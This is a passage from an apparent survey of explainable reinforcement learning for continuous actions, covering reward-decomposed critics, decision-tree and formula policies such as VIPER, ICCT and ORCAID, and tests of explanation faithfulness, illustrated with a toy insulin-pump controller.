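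Several recent robots learn with split critics, mainly to improve training. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) trains a legged robot with an arm using PPO and three critics, for locomotion, manipulation and the timing of foot contacts. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) uses four, including one for movement style. Like PPO's usual critic, these don't take an action as input, so they have no slope with respect to the action that could be used to calculate influence. However, training produces a separate advantage for each group of rewards. An engineer could use these advantages to see that an action the robot tried was good for the arm but bad for its walking. They can't be used to judge an action the robot never tried.

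It isn't clear how much splitting the critic helps these robots. In *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026), a humanoid with two critics had a success rate of 65.2% at reaching, compared with 53.8% with one. But each setup was run only once, and the two also differed in their update rule, training curriculum and reward weights.

Critics that take the action as input are more useful for explanation. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) divides long manipulation tasks into subgoals and trains a critic to value each one. The policy learns to maximise a weighted sum of these values. How steeply each value changes with the action could show whether a movement mainly serves the current subgoal or prepares for a later one, as when a robot grips an object in a way that makes it easier to place.

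In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) trained a real two-armed robot in under an hour per task, using a critic that estimates each reward term separately. Their method detects which parts of the action affect each term. That information could help explain a movement, but the policy chooses discrete codes, and a second network turns them into continuous motion.

### Components with misleading names

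An explanation based on reward components is only as meaningful as those components. Capone and colleagues also write the critic as a weighted sum, but the network learns the parts, so they don't correspond to named rewards. Some goals aren't sums of rewards. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* uses a different kind of decomposition for drug dosing with two objectives, and warns that switching between the resulting controllers may work badly if the learned values are inaccurate.

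Even a simple reward can be split in more than one way. An engineer could leave the basic in-range reward of Ikemoto and colleagues whole, or split it into a constant 1, a penalty of 1 for low glucose and a penalty of 1 for high glucose. The agent would learn from the same total either way, but only the split version can show whether a dose is a compromise between the two dangers.

Two recent medical simulators have rewards with several terms, whose names could mislead. The diabetes reward in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a "survival bonus" for steady glucose, which depends partly on the patient taking no extra insulin, eating nothing and not exercising. If this bonus had the most influence on a decision to withhold insulin, the reason might be those conditions rather than any danger to the patient.

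*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers sepsis treatment with continuous doses of oxygen, fluids and vasopressors. Its reward combines a score for organ failure with a penalty for heavy vasopressor use. The organ-failure component reflects treatment as well as the patient's health, because the standard score uses the vasopressor dose to measure how badly the circulation is failing. Raising the dose therefore worsens this component by definition, even if the patient is improving.

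## Replacing the network with a policy people can read

Attributions, counterfactuals and reward components all leave the neural network in place and describe it a piece at a time. An alternative is to give people a whole policy they can read. The usual choice is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as whether glucose is above 180, until it reaches a leaf that gives the action. An engineer can fit a tree to a trained network, as a surrogate, or train the tree directly by reinforcement learning.

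### VIPER and its weights

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which turns a trained network into a decision tree over several rounds. In each round, the current tree controls the system, the network labels every state the tree reaches with the action it would have chosen, and the program fits a new tree to all the labelled states so far. Before fitting, it resamples the states so that important ones appear more often. The weight of a state is

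V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of following the network. This is close to the score that Amir and Amir use to pick out important moments, and it is large when one wrong move loses the game. A small tree can't copy the network everywhere, so the weights make it accurate where mistakes are most costly.

In the video game Pong, where the paddle can move up, move down or stay, VIPER needed a decision tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

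Most continuous policies can't supply this weight. For policies without a Q-function, such as those trained with PPO, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. For a continuous action, this is the logarithm of a probability density. If the toy pump's policy has a mean of 2.6 units per hour and a standard deviation of 0.2, the weight is 84.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it falls to 13.5, although the average dose is the same. So the weight would mainly measure how much the policy explores. A policy trained with DDPG or TD3 has no density at all, and its critic is often unreliable for the worst action.

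Even with a perfect critic, VIPER would treat any disagreement between the tree and the network as if the tree had chosen the worst action. This simplification is reasonable with three actions, but a tree that outputs a dose will almost never match the network exactly. Under the toy critic, choosing a rate of 2.5 instead of 2.6 lowers the value by 0.01, but VIPER treats it as a loss of 6.76. The true loss in value for any rate a is (a − 2.6)², the squared error that ordinary regression already minimises. A better weight for doses would measure how steeply the value falls on either side of the best rate.

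### DAgger

The rest of VIPER works with continuous actions. It comes from DAgger (dataset aggregation), which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced as a way to copy any kind of expert.

One way to copy a network is to record what it does and fit a tree to the recording, but the tree's errors can compound. If the tree gives slightly too little insulin, glucose might climb to 320, a level it never reached under the network, and the tree would have no example to follow there. Ross and colleagues explain that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 on the states the network visits can lead to as many as 10 expected mistakes in a run of 100 steps, instead of the 0.1 expected if the error rate stayed the same.

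DAgger collects examples from the states that the tree reaches. In the first round, the network controls the simulated patient's pump, and the program fits a tree to the network's actions. From then on, the tree controls the pump and the network only provides labels, so at 320 the label is the rate the network would have delivered. The program adds the new examples to all the earlier ones, fits another tree and repeats. At the end, it keeps the tree that does best in validation.

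*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the labelling as asking whether the expert agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. Two doses almost never match exactly, so the size of the difference matters more than whether they agree. A network can label any number of states, which a human expert could not. But DAgger also lets a half-trained tree control the system, so in medicine it needs a simulator. Recorded treatment alone isn't enough, because the records don't include the states that the tree's doses would have led to.

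### What constant leaves cost

Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree gives one fixed action. This works for a choice between left and right, but a tree needs many leaves to approximate a smoothly varying dose. When the toy controller's glucose reading is steady, its dose rate rises in a straight line from 0 at 120 mg/dL to 5 units per hour at 370 mg/dL. A tree needs 50 leaves to stay within 0.05 units per hour of that line, because each leaf can cover a rise of only 0.1. A single leaf containing the formula 0.02 × (glucose − 120) would match the line exactly.

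A second input makes this much worse. Let glucose vary from 150 to 250 and its change from −1 to +3, a range in which the controller never clips its output. Ordinary splits cut the inputs into rectangles, and staying within 0.05 everywhere takes at least 1,600 of them:

| Kind of split | Kind of leaf | Leaves needed |
|---|---|---|
| One input at a time | Constant | 1,600 |
| Slanted (combines both inputs) | Constant | 40 |
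| None | Linear formula | 1 |

Bastani and colleagues had this problem when they extracted a tree from a PPO policy for HalfCheetah, which has six joint torques. The tree's return was 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189, but the tree had 9,757 nodes.

They also tried linear formulas in the leaves. A tree with one split and two linear leaves was enough to get a perfect score at balancing a pole on a moving cart with a continuous force. The tree learned to imitate a conventional controller rather than a neural network, because they wanted to prove that the system would settle at its target. They could prove this for a small region around the target by analysing the single linear formula that applies there.

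### Training a tree directly

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, use reinforcement learning to train decision trees with linear leaves, without copying a neural network. They call these Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs).

The difficulty is that ordinary splits don't work with gradients. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing, and occasionally it sends a state down a different branch. Earlier researchers used soft splits instead:

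y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w their weights, b the threshold and α the steepness. The tree blends its two branches, giving the left a share of y and the right 1 − y. For example, if glucose, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is 0.8 and its change is 0.3, with weights of 2 and 1 and a threshold of 1, then w·x − b is 0.9. With a steepness of 1, the left branch gets a 71% share and the right 29%. Every leaf contributes to every dose, so nobody can trace a dose to a single rule.

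Converting a soft tree to a hard one after training can ruin its performance. On a task of keeping a car in its lane, one soft tree scored 465 and its hardened version scored −43,526.

An ICCT makes each split hard every time it computes an action, including during training. It first keeps only the input with the largest weight, here glucose, which gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Because this is positive, the tree follows the left branch alone. The split is now a readable rule, "scaled glucose above 0.5". These hard choices have no useful slope, so training uses the straight-through trick, in which the tree acts on the hard choice but the program calculates the gradient as if the choice had been soft. The weight for the change in glucose therefore still receives updates, and the split can switch to that input later. The tree needs no conversion after training, so there is no performance drop from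 converting it.

The same method selects a fixed number of inputs for each leaf's formula. Paleja and colleagues trained the trees with SAC, so each leaf also has a standard deviation, which is used only for exploration during training.

The table compares average scores on six tasks. The first column shows constant-leaf trees that DAgger fitted to a large network, and the next two show directly trained ICCTs.

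| Task | DAgger tree, constant leaves | ICCT, constant leaves | ICCT, two inputs per formula | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 777 | 984 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lunar Lander | 185 | 192 | 258 | 299 |
| Lane Keeping | 395 | 374 | 459 | 478 |
| Single-Lane Ring | 121.5 | 120.5 | 121.9 | 121.7 |
| Multi-Lane Ring | 1,249 | 1,272 | 1,280 | 1,012 |
| Figure-8 | 1,114 | 1,004 | 1,089 | 1,104 |

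The best-known result from this work is that ICCTs have 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than neural networks and outperform them by up to 33%. Both figures come from Multi-Lane Ring, in which a car adjusts its speed and lane to smooth the traffic around it. The ICCT with two inputs per formula has 205 parameters, and the large network has 83,458. But a smaller network with 3,266 parameters scored 1,240, well above the large one. The ICCT is 16 times smaller than the smaller network and scored 3% higher. The 33% is the improvement over the average score of three networks, one of which had only 221 parameters and scored 646.

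In Lunar Lander, making the policy easier to read lowered its score. Paleja and colleagues print a tree with eight leaves and one input per formula. On one path, if the left leg isn't touching the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0, then the main engine's output is 2.1 × angle + 0.2. Trees of this kind averaged 190, just short of the 200 that counts as a successful landing. Allowing every input in every formula raised the average to 300, which matched the large network, but each formula then had nine numbers instead of two.

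A readable policy can still be unsafe. In ten simulated test drives on the I-94 highway in Michigan, a four-leaf tree with one input per formula made 30 unsafe lane changes, while a four-leaf tree with two inputs per formula made none. But a readable tree is easier to check. An engineer can quickly calculate the highest and lowest output that any leaf can give over a range of inputs, which is generally impractical for a large neural network.

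### A study with 34 people

Paleja and colleagues also tested whether people find ICCTs easier to follow. They showed 34 participants a tree, the same kind of tree written out as a paragraph, and a neural network. Participants calculated each model's output by hand from a set of inputs, three times per model. The car's policy outputs an acceleration and a lane change, so each person gave six answers per model.

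People were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly. Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic helped people more with the tree than with the network.

This is direct evidence that people can follow the trees, and few studies in this area provide any. But calculating a neural network's output by hand is so laborious that almost any short rule would do better. The six questions also didn't test whether participants understood why the car slowed down, could predict its behaviour without calculating, or would notice a dangerous rule, such as one that makes the car brake too late.

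### ORCAID

ORCAID, the method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, starts from a trained network and allows slanted splits, which can test a combination of inputs, such as 0.02 × glucose + 0.5 × change > 2.4. The toy controller starts to deliver insulin at exactly this boundary, which a tree that splits on one input at a time could only approximate with a staircase.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the network's policy and group the visited states into clusters, so that common situations don't dominate. Pick cluster centres at random, add a little noise and record the network's action at each resulting state.
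2. Grow a tree. For each split, draw many random slanted boundaries, fit a linear formula on each side and keep the boundary with the lowest average squared error, weighted by the number of states on each side. If the error is still too high, refine the boundary with an evolutionary search. Then drop any input that a leaf's formula hardly needs.
3. Merge neighbouring regions if one formula fits both almost as well as two, and simplify the conditions that define them.
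4. Repeat with DAgger, adding states in which the rules and the network disagree strongly.

The last step has a weakness, which is that its result depends on the units of the action. ORCAID keeps a state if the squared difference between the two actions is more than half the width of the allowed range. For a pump with rates from 0 to 5 units per hour, the two actions must differ by more than about 1.6 units per hour. If the same rates were given in units per minute, the required difference would be about 0.2, which is more than the pump's maximum rate, so ORCAID would never keep a state. Scaling the actions to a standard range first would avoid this.

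In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. ORCAID reduced a DDPG policy for this task to two formulas for the acceleration, where x is position and v is velocity:

- 0.8x + 0.4, if any of three conditions holds
- 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, otherwise

The two rules perform as well as the network. ORCAID scales its inputs between 0 and 1, so the first formula is always positive and the second always negative. This means the policy pushes right in one region and left in the other, and the boundary between the regions explains more about its behaviour than either formula does.

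A drawback of hard splits is that they can make the action jump. At that boundary, a tiny change in position or velocity can switch the acceleration from at least 0.4 to −0.3 or below. Pushing back and forth is the right strategy for this car, but similar jumps can appear where the original policy was smooth, because the program fits the formulas on the two sides separately. On an insulin pump, sensor noise near a boundary could make the dose switch repeatedly between two levels.

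Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with ordinary trees and with Cubist, an older method that combines linear formulas with splits on one input at a time. The table gives each model's return as a percentage of the network's, with the model's size in brackets. Size is roughly the number of coefficients and conditions a person would have to read.

| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
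| Mountain Car | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) |
| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 93% (1,625) | 95% (250) |
| Lunar Lander | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) | 88% (1,161) |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% (19) | 85% (848) | 82% (27) |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) |
| Reacher | 80% (457) | 56% (3,328) | 81% (4,820) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) |
| Hopper | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) | 86% (850) |
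| HalfCheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) |

ORCAID's clear advantage is that its policies are smaller. Cubist had a lower error on seven of the nine tasks in the detailed results, although Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe ORCAID as more faithful than the other methods. A low average error also doesn't guarantee good control. On Inverted Double Pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist had about the same error, but one matched the network's return and the other had a return nearly a third lower.

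Six language models judged readability instead of people, because human studies are costly and depend on who takes part. The judges compared two policies at a time, scoring each from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. On Mountain Car, ORCAID averaged 4.3 and the ordinary tree 2.1. On HalfCheetah, where ORCAID's policy was largest, it scored 2.6 and the tree 3.0. One judge called an ordinary tree for Pendulum "a high-resolution, data-driven lookup table", which is a fair description because a tree with constant leaves approximates a smooth policy with a set of fixed actions.

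These scores are weak evidence that people would understand the rules. Several questions are about the number of regions or parameters, so the scores partly measure size again. ORCAID was also always labelled "Model A", which could have raised its scores if the judges tended to favour the first model. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet checked whether the judges agree with people.

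In a more practical test, the researchers used the rules to look for faults in the network. Swimmer is a simulated chain of links that moves through a fluid, and what works when it bends one way should also work when it bends the other way. The researchers mirrored the conditions of some rules and let the mirrored rules override the network. With models of up to five levels, performance improved significantly in all nine runs, though by at most 2.5%. The network had apparently not fully learned the symmetry, and an engineer could use the rules to decide where to look for the fault.

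### Rules based on example states

People often explain a decision by comparing it with a familiar case. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, built a policy that works this way. It stores a few example states, each with its own action, and averages the actions according to how close the current state is to each example:

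action = (w₁a₁ + … + w_K a_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K + 1)

Each weight wᵢ is a learned constant times e^(−τd²), where d is the distance to example i and τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The extra 1 is the weight of a default action of zero, which dominates when no example is near. Suppose a pump has two examples, a rate of 0.6 at glucose 150 and 2.6 at 250. At 200, if both weights are 4, the rate is 12.8/9, or about 1.4. This is slightly below the midpoint of 1.6 because the default pulls the rate toward zero.

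The default helps explain the policy because small weights show that the current state is unlike the policy's examples. But zero isn't a neutral action for every machine. A pump with these two examples would deliver almost no insulin at a glucose of 500, when the patient urgently needs it.

Each example must be a state that the agent visited. This makes training harder, because the program has to search for good examples by trial and error instead of adjusting them with gradients. When Akrour and colleagues let gradients move the examples freely, the policies became much harder to interpret.

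With ten examples, the policy learned to make a simulated four-legged robot walk. It had 378 parameters, while the neural network had 6,544. Of the policy's parameters, 280 describe the ten example states, which a display could show as pictures. But on all seven tasks, both neural network baselines outperformed the policies that had few enough examples to inspect easily. With the largest number of examples tested (20 or 40, depending on the task), the policies beat PPO on five of the seven tasks. On one two-legged robot, the policy could only stand, even with 40 examples.

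### Other trees, formulas and programs

A tree can also be trained directly without soft splits. Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), which Vos and Verwer proposed in 2024, uses the policy gradient to compute how the output for each visited state should change, then fits a new regression tree to the adjusted outputs. If the tree gives 2.0 units per hour in some state and the gradient points to a higher dose, the next tree's target there might be 2.1. The whole tree can change shape between rounds, but each leaf outputs a constant dose, so approximating a smoothly varying dose still takes many leaves.

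A policy can also be a single formula, like the toy controller's, or a short program. Researchers have used genetic programming, which applies a genetic algorithm to formulas and programs, to search for such policies. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that one such method handles continuous actions but has worked only on simpler problems. Bastani and colleagues point out that neural networks outperformed an early method for writing programs by imitation, even at balancing a pole on a cart.

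Language models can also write these programs. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Liang and colleagues used one to turn written instructions into Python code for controlling a robot. A language model can then revise a program based on its results in a simulator, which makes the search for a good policy less random. The code is a faithful account of the policy because it is what the robot runs, but the comments in it may not be. For example, a line that sets the insulin rate to zero when glucose is below 100 mg/dL does so even if the comment above it gives the wrong reason. The code may also call a neural network to recognise objects, and reading the program doesn't explain what that network does.

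### Copying a network or training a readable policy

A surrogate can differ from its network in the situation someone wants to understand. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified version of Pong. Both had perfect scores over 50 games. But when a program checked all the allowed starting positions, it found one near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. Anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed this fault to the network.

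If the tree replaces the network, this objection no longer applies. Bastani and colleagues added one node to correct the tree, then proved that the corrected tree never loses the simplified game. The proof covers only the tree, so it is useful only if the tree controls the paddle.

A readable policy can be copied from a network or trained directly. Akrour and colleagues argue for direct training, because a simple policy may need a different strategy from the network's. A policy too simple to run like the network might still learn to crawl if trained directly, whereas copying would produce a bad imitation of running. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also notes that trees extracted from an expert policy perform poorly when no tree can approximate that policy well.

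Paleja and colleagues found more mixed results. Among their trees with constant leaves, direct training did better on three tasks and copying with DAgger did better on the other three. ICCTs with two inputs per leaf formula beat both kinds of constant-leaf tree on five of the six tasks, so changing the leaves had a more consistent effect. For continuous actions, the choice of leaf seems to matter at least as much as the choice between copying and direct training.

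Neither approach keeps every policy short. ORCAID's model for HalfCheetah is about 40 times smaller than the network, but it still contains 3,215 numbers, too many for a person to take in. Even so, an engineer can explain any one of the model's actions exactly by finding the one rule that applies in that state and reading six formulas with at most 17 inputs each.

People can understand a policy's rules only if they can also understand its inputs. VIPER's tree for Pong used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which a program extracted from the screen. The robot arm of Azimi and colleagues receives a camera image made up of 12,288 numbers. A split on the redness of one pixel would be perfectly faithful, but an engineer would learn almost nothing from it about why the arm moved. A separate network could first convert the image into the block's position, and a tree could then choose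 the movement, but any error in that position would come from the network, which people still can't read.

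## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Attributions, counterfactuals and surrogates can all describe a network wrongly. Researchers developed most tests for such errors with discrete actions in mind, and nearly all the tests need extra choices when the output is a number.

### Removing the inputs called important

If an explanation identifies the right inputs, removing them should change the policy's behaviour, and removing the others should change it very little. Cheng and colleagues describe this as the common way to test explanations in reinforcement learning.

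With discrete actions, the simplest score is the share of states in which the policy picks the same action after some of its inputs are changed. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this score on six games, all with discrete actions. It sets the inputs that an explanation ranks highest to zero, and the explanation does well if few actions stay the same.

Counting exact matches would be useless for the toy controller, because replacing either input changes the action. At glucose 200 and change +2, the rate is 2.6 units per hour. Replacing glucose with 120 lowers it by 1.6, and replacing the change with 0 lowers it by 1.0. Counting rates within some tolerance of each other as matches solves this problem, but the result then depends on the tolerance. Both inputs matter with a tolerance of 0.5, only glucose matters with 1.2, and neither matters with 2.0.

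As with attributions, the result depends on the replacement value. Zero is sensible for the change in glucose but not for glucose itself, because no living patient has a glucose of 0. At that value the controller would deliver nothing, so glucose would seem to account for all 2.6 units.

Xiong and colleagues also measure the size of the change, which needs no tolerance. They add a little random noise to the top-ranked inputs and calculate the average of

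|f(x) − f(x′)|

where f(x) is the output for the original state and f(x′) the output for the noisy one. For a dose, f can simply be the rate. But someone still has to choose the amount of noise for each input. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for both, noise in glucose moves the toy rate by about 0.016 on average, and noise in the change moves it by 0.4. If the standard deviations reflect how much each input usually varies, say 40 and 2, the averages are about 0.64 and 0.8. At glucose 400 and change +4, a little noise has no effect because the controller clips the rate at 5, so every explanation gets the same score.

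Testing a policy with several outputs also requires a scale for each one. Changing a ventilator's volume per breath by 10 mL is trivial, but changing its rate by 10 breaths per minute is not. Adding up the raw differences would treat the two as equal.

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of explanation methods. Xiong and colleagues compared seven methods on Lunar Lander. TabularSHAP, which applies SHAP to a set of trees that imitates the policy, came first when they hid the important inputs and counted how often the action stayed the same, but fifth when they added noise and measured the change in output. TabularLIME, which fits a simple model around a single state, came fifth on the first score and first on the second. Rankings based on unchanged actions may therefore not hold for continuous actions such as doses.

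Measuring the reward is another way to avoid a tolerance. *RICE* (2024) does this to test explanations that identify critical time steps. It finds the stretch of an episode with the highest average importance, replaces the actions there with random ones, and measures how much the reward changes. The test works the same way for discrete and continuous actions, and four of the paper's eight tasks use simulated robots with continuous joint torques. The test shows whether the actions in that stretch affected the reward, but not which inputs determined the torques.

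### Altering the game

Hiding part of an image tests the network on images that could never occur in the game. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) instead altered the game itself to study saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They found 11 papers that used such maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence.

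Atrey and colleagues tested three claims based on saliency maps of agents that play Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about the same strength. Instead, it faded when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right.

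In Amidar, a game about covering a set of paths while avoiding enemies, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. When the researchers altered the score in four ways, the agent performed worse to varying degrees, but the maps barely changed and so didn't reflect the difference in behaviour. The researchers also found no substantial relationship between an enemy's salience and its distance from the player, even when they moved the enemies themselves, although enemies had seemed more salient when they were close. The researchers conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't establish them.

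These games have discrete actions, but the same approach works for doses and torques. Beylier and colleagues used it when they moved the buttons that a simulated arm had to press. Predictions can also be more precise when the action is continuous. If an agent can only choose between "left" and "right", an explanation can only predict whether it will keep its action or switch. But if an explanation implies that the toy pump would deliver 1.6 units per hour without the rise in glucose, a rate of 1.5 would be close to the prediction, while 2.6 would refute the explanation.

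Later researchers have made such checks more systematic. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a model to highlight the relevant parts of a game image. It measures how often the agent takes the same action when it sees only those parts, and how the probability of that action changes as important pixels are added or removed. In one example, Mario moves left to avoid a dangerous plant, and removing the plant makes him jump to the right instead. For a continuous policy, the first measure would need a tolerance for how close two actions must be to count as the same, and the second would have to track changes in the policy's output instead of an action's probability.

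Nobody knows the true explanation of a large network's output, so Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, built a complex system with known workings. They recreated the Atari console in software that can calculate gradients, and its memory and screen matched a reference version exactly on all 64 games tested. Researchers can compare an attribution with what the console computes. So far, Maier and colleagues have shown this only in a small study of how the joystick affects the screen. Researchers also know only the console's mechanism, not that of an agent playing on it, so an attribution method could pass this test and still fail on a trained policy.

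### How a small error grows

For a surrogate with continuous actions, researchers usually report the mean squared error instead of counting how often its actions match the original policy's. The mean squared error doesn't measure how the surrogate's errors affect the system over time.

Suppose a machine's distance from its target is x, and an action u changes it to

x′ = 1.1x + u

Without any action, the machine's distance x from the target grows by 10% per step. The original policy, u = −0.6x, halves that distance each step. If the machine starts at the target, the policy outputs 0 and the machine stays there.

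One surrogate always outputs 0.01. In the only state that the original policy visits, its error is 0.01 at every step. But when this surrogate controls the machine, x goes from 0 to 0.01, then to 1.1 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.021, then to 0.0331. After n steps,

x = 0.01 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1

Since 1.1⁵⁰ is about 117.4, the distance after 50 steps is 0.1 × (117.4 − 1), or about 11.6. If the errors had added up without growing, it would be 0.5.

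A second surrogate outputs −0.6x + 0.02. Its error is twice as large as the first surrogate's, so its squared error is four times as large, but it corrects for drift the same way the original policy does.

| Step | Distance with the first surrogate (error 0.01) | Distance with the second surrogate (error 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 11.64 | 0.04 |

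If the reward at each step is −x², the first surrogate's return over 50 steps is about −769 and the second's is about −0.08. Choosing the surrogate with the lower error would therefore mean choosing the first, which fails.

Measuring the error in the states that the surrogate itself reaches would reveal the problem. At a distance of 11.6, the original policy would output about −7, not 0.01. This is why DAgger trains surrogates on the states they reach. The damage also depends on the system. If the system's 1.1 were 0.9, the first surrogate would never drift more than 0.1 from the target.

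Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that part of this difficulty comes from continuous actions. They prove that a learner can copy a smooth rule more closely as it sees more examples, yet have no chance of matching the rule exactly on a new input. Ross and colleagues' guarantee that mistakes grow at most with the square of the run's length assumes that the copy usually picks exactly the right action, which is realistic for a short list of actions but not for continuous doses.

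Simchowitz and colleagues also construct systems in which small disturbances die out, both when nothing acts on the system and when the expert controls it. Even in these systems, the error of a smooth, deterministic copy of the expert trained only on recordings can grow by about 5% per step, or about 130-fold over 100 steps, until it reaches a limit. The recordings fit two possible systems, and the expert's behaviour for one would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match the expert.

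These are worst cases, and sufficiently varied recordings avoid them. In simulations, diffusion policies drifted less than an ordinary network, and action chunks reduced the drift further. Training a surrogate with DAgger also helps, but a surrogate fitted only to hospital records doesn't get that benefit.

With discrete actions too, a surrogate that agrees more closely with the policy can perform worse, so measuring agreement is no substitute for measuring return. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) turn written explanations into rules, compare the rules' actions with the policy's, and then let the rules control the system. In the discrete version of Mountain Car, rules that sorted each input into six levels agreed with the policy better than rules with two levels, with F1 scores (a measure of agreement) of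 86.2 and 60.9 out of 100. But the six-level rules earned a lower reward, −81.7 compared with −69.7, where −100 means failure.

### Measuring readability without people

A surrogate with low error and a high return may still be too complicated to read, and testing readability with people is expensive. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) test it by computer instead. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate larger networks. The small policies were linear formulas, trees with ordinary or slanted splits, and very small networks.

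Their first measure is how long a program takes to compute one action, a proxy for the effort of working out the action by hand. Their second is the program's size in bytes, a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. To make the comparison fair, they rewrote every policy as plain Python code that does one operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same type had nearly the same scores regardless of their size.

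The two measures can rank policies differently. Trees compute an action faster than networks because each decision follows a single path, but a small network can be shorter than a large tree. A small network offered the best compromise between readability and reward on the discrete version of Lunar Lander, and a tree did on Pong.

About 5,000 of the policies controlled simulated robots with continuous torques: Swimmer, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Hopper. DAgger produced better policies than copying the network's recorded actions. On average, the small policies still performed clearly worse than the networks they imitated, but on simpler control tasks they almost always did about as well. Some fairly readable policies did reach the score of 3,000 that the researchers counted as solving HalfCheetah. The researchers had lowered the threshold for some tasks, including Hopper's from 3,800 to 2,000,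 because they found the usual values too strict.

They also tested which properties of a task best predict how readable its policies are. The number of inputs accounted for 81% of the predictive importance for running time and 36% for size, while the number of actions accounted for only 1% and 2%. This suggests that explanations get long mainly because policies have many inputs. But the analysis counts four discrete actions and four continuous torques as the same number of actions, so it can't isolate the effect of making actions continuous.

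### An explanation under attack

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) explains a whole policy with a graph. Each node is a group of similar states, and each arrow is an action that leads from one group to another. Two critics add estimates of the task reward and the risk of breaking a safety rule.

They tested the graphs on a navigation task with continuous states and actions, in which an agent trained with SAC must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. In some runs, an adversary forced the agent to take harmful actions at a rate of 50%. Other agents used one of three safety methods: AdvExRL, RRL-MF or SQRL. The table shows how often the graph predicted the agent's action and how far its two value estimates were from the critics' values.

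| Agent | Actions matched | Error in risk | Error in task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no attack | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| SAC, under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| AdvExRL | 34.3% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

Under attack, the share of matching actions fell by about a third and the error in task reward rose, while the error in risk hardly changed. Some of the drop is expected, because the graph then has to describe a mix of the agent's and the adversary's actions. Shefin and colleagues state that the error in risk is below 33.5% even under attack, but only the AdvExRL result is that low.

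The 63.4% share of matching actions is hard to interpret because its definition omits how close two actions must be to count as a match. The result is poor if a match means moving in roughly the same direction, but could be very good if it means applying almost the same force.

### Can people predict the next action?

With discrete actions, a study can count how often people predict the right one. For a dose, it must also decide how close a prediction has to be to count as correct, and a wider margin makes the same predictions look more accurate. Suppose the toy controller's rates are spread evenly between 0 and 5 units per hour. Someone who knows nothing about the rule and always guesses 2.5 will be within 0.5 of the true rate 20% of the time and within 1.0 of it 40% of the time. Reporting the average error avoids the choice of margin. Always guessing 2.5 gives an average error of 1.25,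 so a useful explanation should reduce people's average error well below that.

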